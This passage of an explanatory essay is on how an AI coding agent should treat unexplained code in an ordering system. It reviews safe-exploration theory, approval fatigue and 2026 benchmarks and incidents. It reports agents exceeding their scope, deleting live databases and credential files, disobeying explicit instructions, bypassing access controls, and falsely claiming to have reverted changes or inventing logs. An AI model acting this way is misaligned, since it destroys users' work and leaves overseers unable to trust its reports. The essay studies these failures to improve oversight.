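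Most theories of learning avoid the difficulty by assuming that every mistake is recoverable. They may, for example, return the agent to its starting point at regular intervals. Plaut and colleagues point out that researchers also avoid it, less obviously, by judging the agent only on how well it acts from wherever it has ended up. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, because no action it could take would help. An agent that destroyed half the ordering system and then ran the rest efficiently would also get a perfect score.

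### Exploration that ends in destruction

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens to an agent that explores thoroughly in a world where some mistakes are permanent. It covers asymptotically optimal agents, which are guaranteed, in any environment that a computer program could describe, to eventually do about as well as anything could from their current position.

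To keep that guarantee, the agent must never stop trying every sequence of actions in situations that keep recurring. If it gave up on one, there is a possible environment that matches everything it has seen so far but in which that sequence would earn far more than any other. The agent would never find this out, so it would fall short of the best possible result there.

If each attempt at something has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. Cohen and colleagues proved a more general result: with probability 1, any event either happens or becomes "inaccessible", which roughly means that nothing the agent does could bring it about any longer. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because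 an advanced agent that can't find a way to destroy itself must have lost many other abilities too.

The theorem also covers other events, such as the permanent loss of a customer database. It assumes that the agent can never secure near-maximum reward forever, since an agent that could would not need to explore further. Cohen and colleagues note that, even without this assumption, the conclusion holds for every existing agent with this guarantee.

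The result is less alarming for a maintainer than it sounds, because it concerns infinite time and no company needs an agent that would eventually be optimal in every conceivable environment. An agent that only has to run one ordering system well can leave some things untried. The theorem is a good argument against testing every unknown function on the live system until no doubt remains.

Exploring less often doesn't solve the problem either. Cohen and colleagues mention that an agent can fail to learn patterns that appear at longer and longer intervals if its random experiments become steadily rarer.

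Their alternative is an agent named Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor who can choose actions on its behalf. The more Mentee expects to learn from letting the mentor act for a while, the more likely it is to hand over control. Because there is only a limited amount to learn, it hands over control less and less, and in the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor.

### Why questions can become rare

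Mentee has to track the probability of every possible description of the world, which is rarely practical. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces this with the simpler idea that an agent can apply an answer to similar cases.

In this model, the agent meets a series of situations, and in each it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the series. This is demanding because even small risks add up over a long series.

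The first result is discouraging. In general, an agent must either keep asking at a steady rate forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would never cause one. The agent can do better under two assumptions. The first, called local generalization, limits how much worse the mentor's advice can become when the agent applies it to a slightly different case:

|*μ*(*x*, *π*(*x*)) − *μ*(*x*, *π*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *x*′).

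Here *μ* is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, *π*(*x*) is what the mentor would do in the agent's present situation *x*, *π*(*x*′) is what the mentor would do in another situation *x*′, and *L* is a constant. The other assumption is that the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough for an agent to learn in an ordinary setting, where mistakes are harmless.

Plaut and colleagues describe an agent that, given both, becomes almost as good as the mentor at avoiding catastrophe while asking in a smaller and smaller share of cases. Suppose unknown functions came in 40 families, and one answer safely covered a whole family. The agent would need at most 40 questions, equal to 4% of the functions in a system with 1,000 and 0.04% in one with 100,000.

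An agent could avoid catastrophe by never doing anything useful, so Plaut and colleagues' 2025 paper also measures ordinary reward. It compares the agent with a mentor who started from the same position, so early damage counts against the agent for as long as it lasts. The agent begins with no knowledge of its environment and is never reset. Under similar assumptions, its average shortfall in reward per step and the rate at which it asks the mentor for help both approach zero over time.

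These statements are about the very long run. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the bound on the average shortfall after *T* steps shrinks roughly like *T* raised to the power −1/(2*n* + 2). Cutting the bound to a tenth therefore takes about 10,000 times as many steps when *n* is 1, and about 10²² times as many when *n* is 10. This is a worst-case bound, and a real agent could learn much faster, but the theorem alone doesn't show that an agent could safely stop asking within a year.

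The similarity assumption is also less reliable for unknown functions. Two functions may have the same 40 lines of code, even though one enforces a legal cap and the other is left over from a promotion. An agent that compared only the code would treat them as the same case, so if it were told it could remove the promotional function, it would remove the legal cap too. The agent also has to compare what distinguishes the functions, such as which products the limits cover and which department each function serves, but it often lacks this information about an unknown function.

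### When there is no mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) considers an agent that can't ask anybody. It can commit, which means following a method that works well in familiar situations, or abstain for a reward of zero. Committing can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward changes gradually as situations become less familiar, by at most *L* per unit of distance.

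This lets the agent limit its risk. Suppose committing earns 0.5 in the most familiar situation and *L* is 0.1. At a distance of 3 from that situation, the reward must be at least 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so committing is safe. At 10, the agent could lose 0.5, which it may be willing to risk to learn more. At 1,000, it could lose 99.5. The agent that Liaw and Plaut propose therefore experiments within a trusted region around familiar situations, stops wherever the evidence shows that committing does harm, and abstains everywhere else.

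Liaw and Plaut show that the agent's average loss compared with perfect choices shrinks towards zero, as long as the situations keep coming from the same source. But if every situation is far from familiar, no agent can have such a guarantee, and they conclude that the agent should always abstain.

A maintainer can follow this rule by removing the kinds of code it has removed safely before and leaving unfamiliar functions alone. The rule's weakness is its assumption that abstaining is always safe, which is nearly true of `adjust_batch()` but false of a function that leaks customers' addresses every night. The agent in the model learns nothing when it abstains, but a maintainer that leaves `adjust_batch()` running can still learn by watching the logs.

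### Approval fatigue

The mentor in these theorems answers every question with equal care, which real people don't do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, compared with 93% earlier.

To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

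The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so people may be more careful at work. Anthropic was also testing its own product. But neither point explains why the testers refused less often as the session went on. The obvious explanation is that each harmless prompt made them less likely to read the next one. An agent that asks about everything can therefore get less real supervision than one that seldom asks.

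Auto mode let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People will review those changes better if an automatic check has already handled the routine ones.

How an agent asks also seems to matter. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some users who rejected a plan probably just wanted a different approach, but they must at least have read it. An agent with fifty unknown functions should therefore send one plan that groups similar functions and lists the most dangerous first, rather than fifty separate prompts.

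Asking the owner about a function is worthwhile only if the expected saving is greater than the value of the owner's time. By the figures in the previous section, a perfect answer about `adjust_batch()` is worth about 1,800 dollars. If there is a one-in-three chance that the owner knows the answer, asking is worth about 600 dollars, far more than a few minutes of the owner's time. If a perfect answer would save only five dollars, the agent should leave the function alone without asking.

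### Owners who do not know

An owner who has never heard of `adjust_batch()` can still permit the agent to remove it, but that permission is hardly evidence that removal is safe. The warehouse clerk may know exactly what would go wrong but have no authority to approve the removal. The agent should ask the clerk what removal would affect and ask the owner to decide.

Suppose the agent puts the chance that somebody needs the function at 0.11, and the owner says that nobody uses it. An owner who knows little about the system might say this 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false. The probability then becomes

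(0.11 × 0.6) / (0.11 × 0.6 + 0.89 × 0.9) ≈ 0.08.

If the clerk would wrongly say the same thing only 10% of the time, the clerk's answer would lower the probability to about 0.01. The agent should therefore ask people how they know, because "I checked with the warehouse" is much stronger evidence than "I've never heard of it".

If only the company's money is at stake, the owner may still accept an 8% risk once the agent has explained it. But the owner can't accept a risk on behalf of somebody in the loading bay, or waive a legal limit on chemical sales. If the function might protect other people, the agent should ask whoever is responsible for their safety, and decline to remove the function without an answer.

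### Owners who cannot be reached

If nobody replies, the agent should not treat the silence as permission. It should usually leave the function as it is and carry on with other work. Leaving `adjust_batch()` in place costs 200 dollars a year, so waiting another week for an answer costs about four dollars.

Waiting is harder to defend when the function is doing harm. Suppose the agent finds a function that sends customers' addresses to an unknown server every night, but disabling anything is outside the agent's scope and the owner is on a plane. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the agent has to stay within its scope and let the function run.

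The rule is still reasonable. The unknown server might belong to the courier company, and switching off the function would then stop tomorrow's deliveries. And if agents could drop their limits whenever they judged the situation urgent, an owner could never rely on those limits. But obeying the rule may do a lot of harm, which the owner can reduce beforehand by naming a second person to contact and giving the agent a narrow emergency power. For example, the owner might let the agent pause, for up to 24 hours, any function that sends customer data outside the company, provided it tells both contacts immediately.

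An agent also needs a rule for when to give up. In Anthropic's auto mode, the agent may look for a safer method after the check blocks an action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks a person. If no person is available, the session ends.

### A good question about `adjust_batch()`

The worst way to ask about the function would be "`adjust_batch()` appears to be unused. Delete it?" That wording invites a yes and leaves out everything the owner needs to know. On 30 November, the agent could send this instead:

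> Do you know why `adjust_batch()` exists, or who might know? It lowers order quantities to the limits in a table that costs $200 a year to keep. I found no calls from 1 September to 29 November, and older logs no longer exist. I also found no explanation in the code, change history or support tickets. The most serious possibility I can think of is that it enforces a legal limit on chemical sales. May I switch it off until 15 January to see whether anyone needs it? I would keep the code and the table, and hold any order that the function would have reduced until somebody had checked it. Someone would need to be available to do this on 31 December. You could switch the function back on at any time, and I would ask you again before deleting anything. If I don't hear from you, I will leave it running.

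In the message, the agent asks for information and permission separately, so the owner can reply "I don't know, but try it" or "Ask the compliance department first". The agent names one action, one function and an end date, so the owner knows what a yes would cover. It also tells the owner what it didn't check, the worst outcome it has thought of, and what will happen if nobody answers.

The agent should state its doubts plainly even though they make approval less likely. It is trying to finish its task, and it chooses which facts the owner sees. If it left out the legal limit, the owner would be approving a much smaller risk than the one the company was taking.

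When the reply comes, the agent should record it next to the function, with the name of the person who gave it, the date and the exact action they approved. Without these details, a later session may find another function that lowers order quantities and take the old reply as permission to switch that one off too. If the record reads "switch off `adjust_batch()` until 15 January", the later session can see that it has to ask again.

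## What present agents do

An agent can ask a good question about `adjust_batch()` only if it notices that there is something it doesn't know. In 2026, several research groups tested how well agents keep to what their users want by giving them ordinary tasks in isolated copies of systems and checking what the agents changed.

### Instructions that leave something out

Ji and colleagues built the benchmark UnderspecBench from 69 routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting old branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each job, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The versions differ in how clearly the user states the action, how precisely the user identifies the target, and whether the wording places the job on a contained development system or on a shared one where a mistake would spread. The system stayed the same in every version, so any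 difference in behaviour came from the wording.

The study tested five combinations of harness and model with all approval prompts turned off. After each run, a program compared the system with a list of what the agent should have changed. An agent counted as crossing a boundary if it changed the wrong thing or changed more than the job required.

| Harness and model | Did the job and nothing else | Crossed a boundary | Asked a question |
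|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

In most of the remaining runs the agent refused, stopped after describing a plan, or ended without a useful reply. The agent crossed a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. DeepSeek-v4 did the job correctly most often and also crossed boundaries most often, because it acted in 83% of its runs and almost never asked.

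Agents did worst when the target was vague. Of the runs in which they acted, 67.9% were fully correct when the instruction named the exact target, but only 8.6% were when it could have meant any of several things. In the ambiguous cases, the agents usually picked a plausible candidate and went ahead.

Signs of high stakes made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the wording suggested a contained system and in 64.0% when it suggested a shared one. An agent that weighed the loss *L* from a mistake should have acted noticeably less often in the second case. The test is fairly weak, since the stakes appeared only in the wording and had only two levels, but none of the five combinations changed by more than about five percentage points.

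The agents did ask more often as the target became vaguer. Ji and colleagues suggest that an ambiguous target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, such as which of three branches the user means, whereas danger alone doesn't. If they are right, an agent may be less likely to ask about `adjust_batch()` than about two branches with similar names, because it knows which function it is looking at but not what the function is for.

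These percentages don't predict how often agents make mistakes in real work. Many of the prompts were deliberately vague, and nobody was there to reject a bad command. A company that always named the exact target would presumably see fewer mistakes, but it can't name the target when it asks an agent to find savings.

### Telling the agent what it may touch

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies harmless requests that an agent could complete without exceeding its authority. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are project documents, two are rubbish, and the fifth, `.env.old`, holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three of the four agent products tested deleted `.env.old`, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five files. The name `.env.old` suggests an outdated backup, and an agent would have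 had to look for another copy to learn that there wasn't one.

To see whether clearer instructions help, the researchers wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one stated what the user had authorised. They ran both versions in Claude Code with three models.

| Model | Overstepped with the statement | Overstepped without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
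| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The true effect may be smaller. In a larger set of 500 scenarios, where four other features also varied, the difference between no scope statement and an explicit one shrank to about three percentage points for the two models analysed, too small to distinguish from chance. When the small experiment was repeated with MiniMax-M2.7 and no statement, the agent overstepped in 6.6% of runs, compared with 21.1% the first time. A scope statement takes only a minute to write, though, so an owner should include one even if it prevents few mistakes.

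The choice of harness seemed to matter more. Across the 500 scenarios, OpenHands, which the researchers describe as asking before it continues, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. The other three products overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs inside OpenHands and 27.7% inside Claude Code. OpenHands also completed slightly more of the tasks than the others did, so its lower rates weren't a result of doing less.

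Clean-up tasks were an exception. In a repeat of the experiment, OpenHands overstepped in 20% of them and Claude Code in 8%. The difference could easily be chance, since there were only 25 such scenarios. Still, clean-up is the kind of work an agent looking for savings does. One scenario includes folders named `legacy` and `old_scripts` that nobody has explained. A cautious agent would delete only the temporary files and leave both folders alone. In one version of this scenario, OpenHands with GLM-4.6 crossed four boundaries, more than were crossed by a script the researchers had written to imitate a reckless agent.

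### A second study reverses the ranking

Several of the same researchers then built a system that searches for scenarios likely to make a given agent overstep. In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four harnesses with five models each, with 500 runs per combination and 10,000 in total. SNARE gives each of 24 kinds of overstepping at least 15 runs. It uses the rest on whatever has made that agent overstep most often so far, and it adds small pressures to the prompt or the files.

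Agents overstepped in 19.51% of the runs. The rate ranged from 4.8% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2% for OpenHands with GLM-5. OpenHands, the best harness in the first study, was now the worst, averaging 36.2%, compared with 11.2% to 16.1% for the others. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, its rate rose from 1.1% to 42.8%.

Part of the reason is probably a stricter scoring rule. SNARE counts any run in which the agent adds or deletes a file without being asked, so a forgotten test script counts as much as a deleted password file. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenHands left unrequested files behind in 14.5% to 78% of runs where it was asked only to execute or test a function. But Claude Code did so in 79%, so leaving files behind can't fully explain why OpenHands did so much worse than Claude Code in SNARE.

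Qu and colleagues describe their figures as rates at which SNARE can provoke overstepping, which will be higher than the rates in ordinary work. Both studies provide evidence that the harness matters more than the model. In SNARE, the harness accounted for 56% of the explained variation between harness-model combinations and the model for 21%, and the rest depended on how the two were paired. The studies found different harnesses to be safest, so a company shouldn't choose one from either ranking. It would learn more by using a copy of its own system to test the exact harness, model and settings it plans to use.

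### Finding one useless file

Do and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to the problem of unknown code. They moved a file from an unrelated project into a package of two to nine working Python files, which broke the moved file's imports (its references to other code). They asked an agent to remove the irrelevant file without telling it which one to remove. An automatic checker had confirmed that only the moved file had broken imports, so the agent could have identified it by reading the code.

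In a simpler version, the researchers named the file to delete, and none of the agents in the table below deleted anything else. When the agents had to work out which file was useless, they often deleted working files too.

| Harness and model | Deleted other files | Failed the reading check | Judged to have failed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents, GPT-5 | 92% | 2% | 74% |
| smolagents, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% | 70% | 72% |
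| smolagents, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 70% | 36% | 30% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 66% | 16% | 22% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 24% | 16% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 26% | 100% | 28% |
| Agno, GPT-5 | 48% | 18% | 84% |
| Agno, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 76% | 90% |
| Agno, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 10% | 46% | 86% |

Across all their tasks, Do and colleagues found that the most common misbehaviour was failing to read the necessary files properly, which affected up to 98.5% of runs on some tasks. An agent fails their reading check if it misses a required file or opens one outside the expected list, so the figure could also include agents that investigated more thoroughly than the researchers expected. When the researchers inspected the runs, however, they mostly saw agents that had acted too soon, for example by moving a function without looking at the files that used it.

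The table suggests that reading is not enough to prevent wrong deletions. The five combinations that failed the reading check least often deleted other files in 48% to 92% of runs, while the other four did so in 10% to 32%. GPT-5 in smolagents almost always read what it was supposed to, but still deleted a working file in nine runs out of ten. So if an agent says it has read `adjust_batch()` and everything around it, that is only weak evidence that its conclusion is right.

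Nor can an owner rely on a report that the task is finished. A language model judged whether each agent had done what the user asked. For OpenHands with GPT-5, it failed only 22% of runs, although the agent had deleted other files in 66%. In at least 44% of runs, the judge accepted the result even though working code had gone. (The judge agreed with people on this question only 72% of the time, but the researchers counted the deletions by comparing the files, without a judge.)

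Written rules did little to improve the agents' behaviour. The rules required agents to inspect related files first and delete files only when the task clearly required it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average rate across 11 kinds of misbehaviour went from 12.8% to 13.0% in smolagents and from 18.2% to 17.0% in OpenHands. When a second model also gave the agent a few narrow tools chosen for the task, such as one that lists every file mentioning a function, the averages fell to 6.1% and 12.3%. Unrequested deletions fell less, from 3.3% to 2.5% and from 7.0% to 4.4%. OpenHands could still bypass the narrow tools by using its file editor and command line, so a company that provides a safe way to delete a function should also remove the unsafe ways.

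### What users report

Benchmarks contain only the situations that researchers think to build. Al Hasan and Biswas looked for failures in real use. They collected 16,586 reports from the public issue trackers of 13 coding models and tools, and used three language models to pick out possible safety failures. They then checked the remaining 789 reports by hand and confirmed 547 incidents.

Of these incidents, 326, or 60%, rated high or critical on a five-point scale. "Critical" means immediate and irreversible harm, as when an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code and destroyed 23 days of work. "High" means severe damage that could be repaired with a lot of effort. The agent disobeyed an explicit instruction in 221 incidents, carried out a destructive operation in 134, and bypassed an access control in 100. An incident could belong to more than one of these categories.

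These numbers don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. People are more likely to report a deleted database than a misplaced comment, so the 60% describes the incidents that users chose to report, not the chance that a mistake will be serious. Trackers also miss damage that appears late, because users may never connect it with the agent.

In 86 of the reported incidents, the agent claimed to have done or checked something without evidence that it had, and in 53 it produced false evidence, such as an invented log. If an agent cites a log entry to show that nobody uses `adjust_batch()`, somebody else should open the log before approving a permanent deletion.

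### Four incidents

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. Qu and colleagues cite a count of 1,206 records about executives and more than 1,196 about companies. The agent didn't need to know what the records were for, because the freeze ruled out changing any of them. It acted as though it could still run commands on the live system, and its access allowed it to. Somebody should have removed its write access to live data until the freeze ended.

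In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running a Claude model, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. According to Ji and colleagues, the agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a copy used for testing. It treated the command as part of that task, apparently without checking which system the command would affect. Qu and colleagues note that the command ran without a confirmation prompt, and that the backups were stored in the same place as the data, so they were deleted too. An agent that saves a copy of the limits table before deleting it should make sure that the same command can't delete both.

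The third incident comes from a developer's report in Al Hasan and Biswas' collection. In September 2025, the developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live service and told it: "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the service failed to start. The agent then said it had reversed the change when it hadn't. It also added a library that it only assumed would run on that platform, which crashed the live service. A trial run on the same platform would have revealed the crash, and comparing the files with their earlier versions would have shown that the change was still there. The second failure shows that a rule against changing existing code doesn't make new code safe.

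In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude had treated a restriction as an obstacle to its task and worked around it instead of stopping. The evaluations were not isolated enough to contain its mistakes. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

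These incidents are better evidence about whether agents stay within their authority than about how they handle unknown functions. At Replit and in the September 2025 case, the agent disobeyed an instruction, and understanding the system better might not have stopped it. The PocketOS and incompatible library incidents are closer to the `adjust_batch()` problem, because in both the agent relied on a guess about what its action would affect.

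### Agents that keep too much

An agent can also fail by leaving useless code in place, but these studies contain much less evidence about that. The best evidence comes from the search for one useless file. Agno with Gemini 2.5 Flash deleted other files in only 14% of runs, but the judge found that it had failed the task in 90%. It therefore failed without deleting anything it shouldn't have in at least 76% of runs, and presumably it often left the useless file in place. Some of the low deletion rates in that table may reflect agents that achieved very little rather than careful ones.

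Al Hasan and Biswas found 25 incidents in which an agent made a system's design worse. In one, the agent wrote wrappers in an outdated style around a deployment script when it could have updated the existing function. This fits the complaint that agents preserve whatever they find and add to it. Destructive incidents outnumber these 134 to 25, but that doesn't show that agents are more likely to delete too much than to keep too much. People rarely file safety reports about unused functions, and most maintainability problems fall on the second-lowest level of the severity scale.

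Agents can also create useless things that a later maintainer has to explain. In another of the reported incidents, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a 35-megabyte development dataset. The agent chose a database meant for large businesses, at 375 dollars a month, and duplicated several other services. The developer noticed six months later, when the bill came to 2,400 dollars instead of about 30. If an agent chose a database and nobody has looked at the bill since, the database's high cost is weaker evidence that somebody once needed its capacity.

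### What a direct test would need

None of these five studies directly tests how an agent handles a function whose purpose nobody has explained. They measure whether an agent stays within limits the researchers set, so a harmful deletion would pass if the owner had authorised it. An agent could also score lower for investigating, because Qu and colleagues count some unauthorised reading of sensitive files as overstepping.

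The models tested are also no longer new. Do and colleagues used models from 2025, and the most recent ones in the other benchmarks, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, have successors. Xu and Wu used a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, which sometimes rewrote working code until they added one sentence to its instructions. This suggests that newer agents still make changes nobody asked for, and that they can respond well to a clear instruction. It doesn't show how well they recognise what they don't know.

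A direct test could put the same 40 lines of code in three systems. In the first, an old support ticket shows that the limits in the code enforce a law. In the second, records show that the limits belonged to a promotion that has ended. In the third, no record explains the limits, but a simulated warehouse clerk can answer questions. The logs in all three would cover 90 days that don't include December. The researchers would count both functions wrongly removed and functions wrongly kept, because if they counted only wrong removals, an agent that removed nothing would get a perfect score. They would also check whether the agent could say what removing the code would break, for whom and when, and whether it had asked the clerk.

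Such a test would have to be large to justify permanent deletion. By the rule of three, an agent would need about 750 deletions without a mistake to show that its error rate was below 0.4%, the threshold for `adjust_batch()`. The threshold for switching functions off and archiving them was about 9%, so 34 correct decisions in a row would be enough to show that an agent could do this safely, provided that the test cases resembled the functions it would meet at work.
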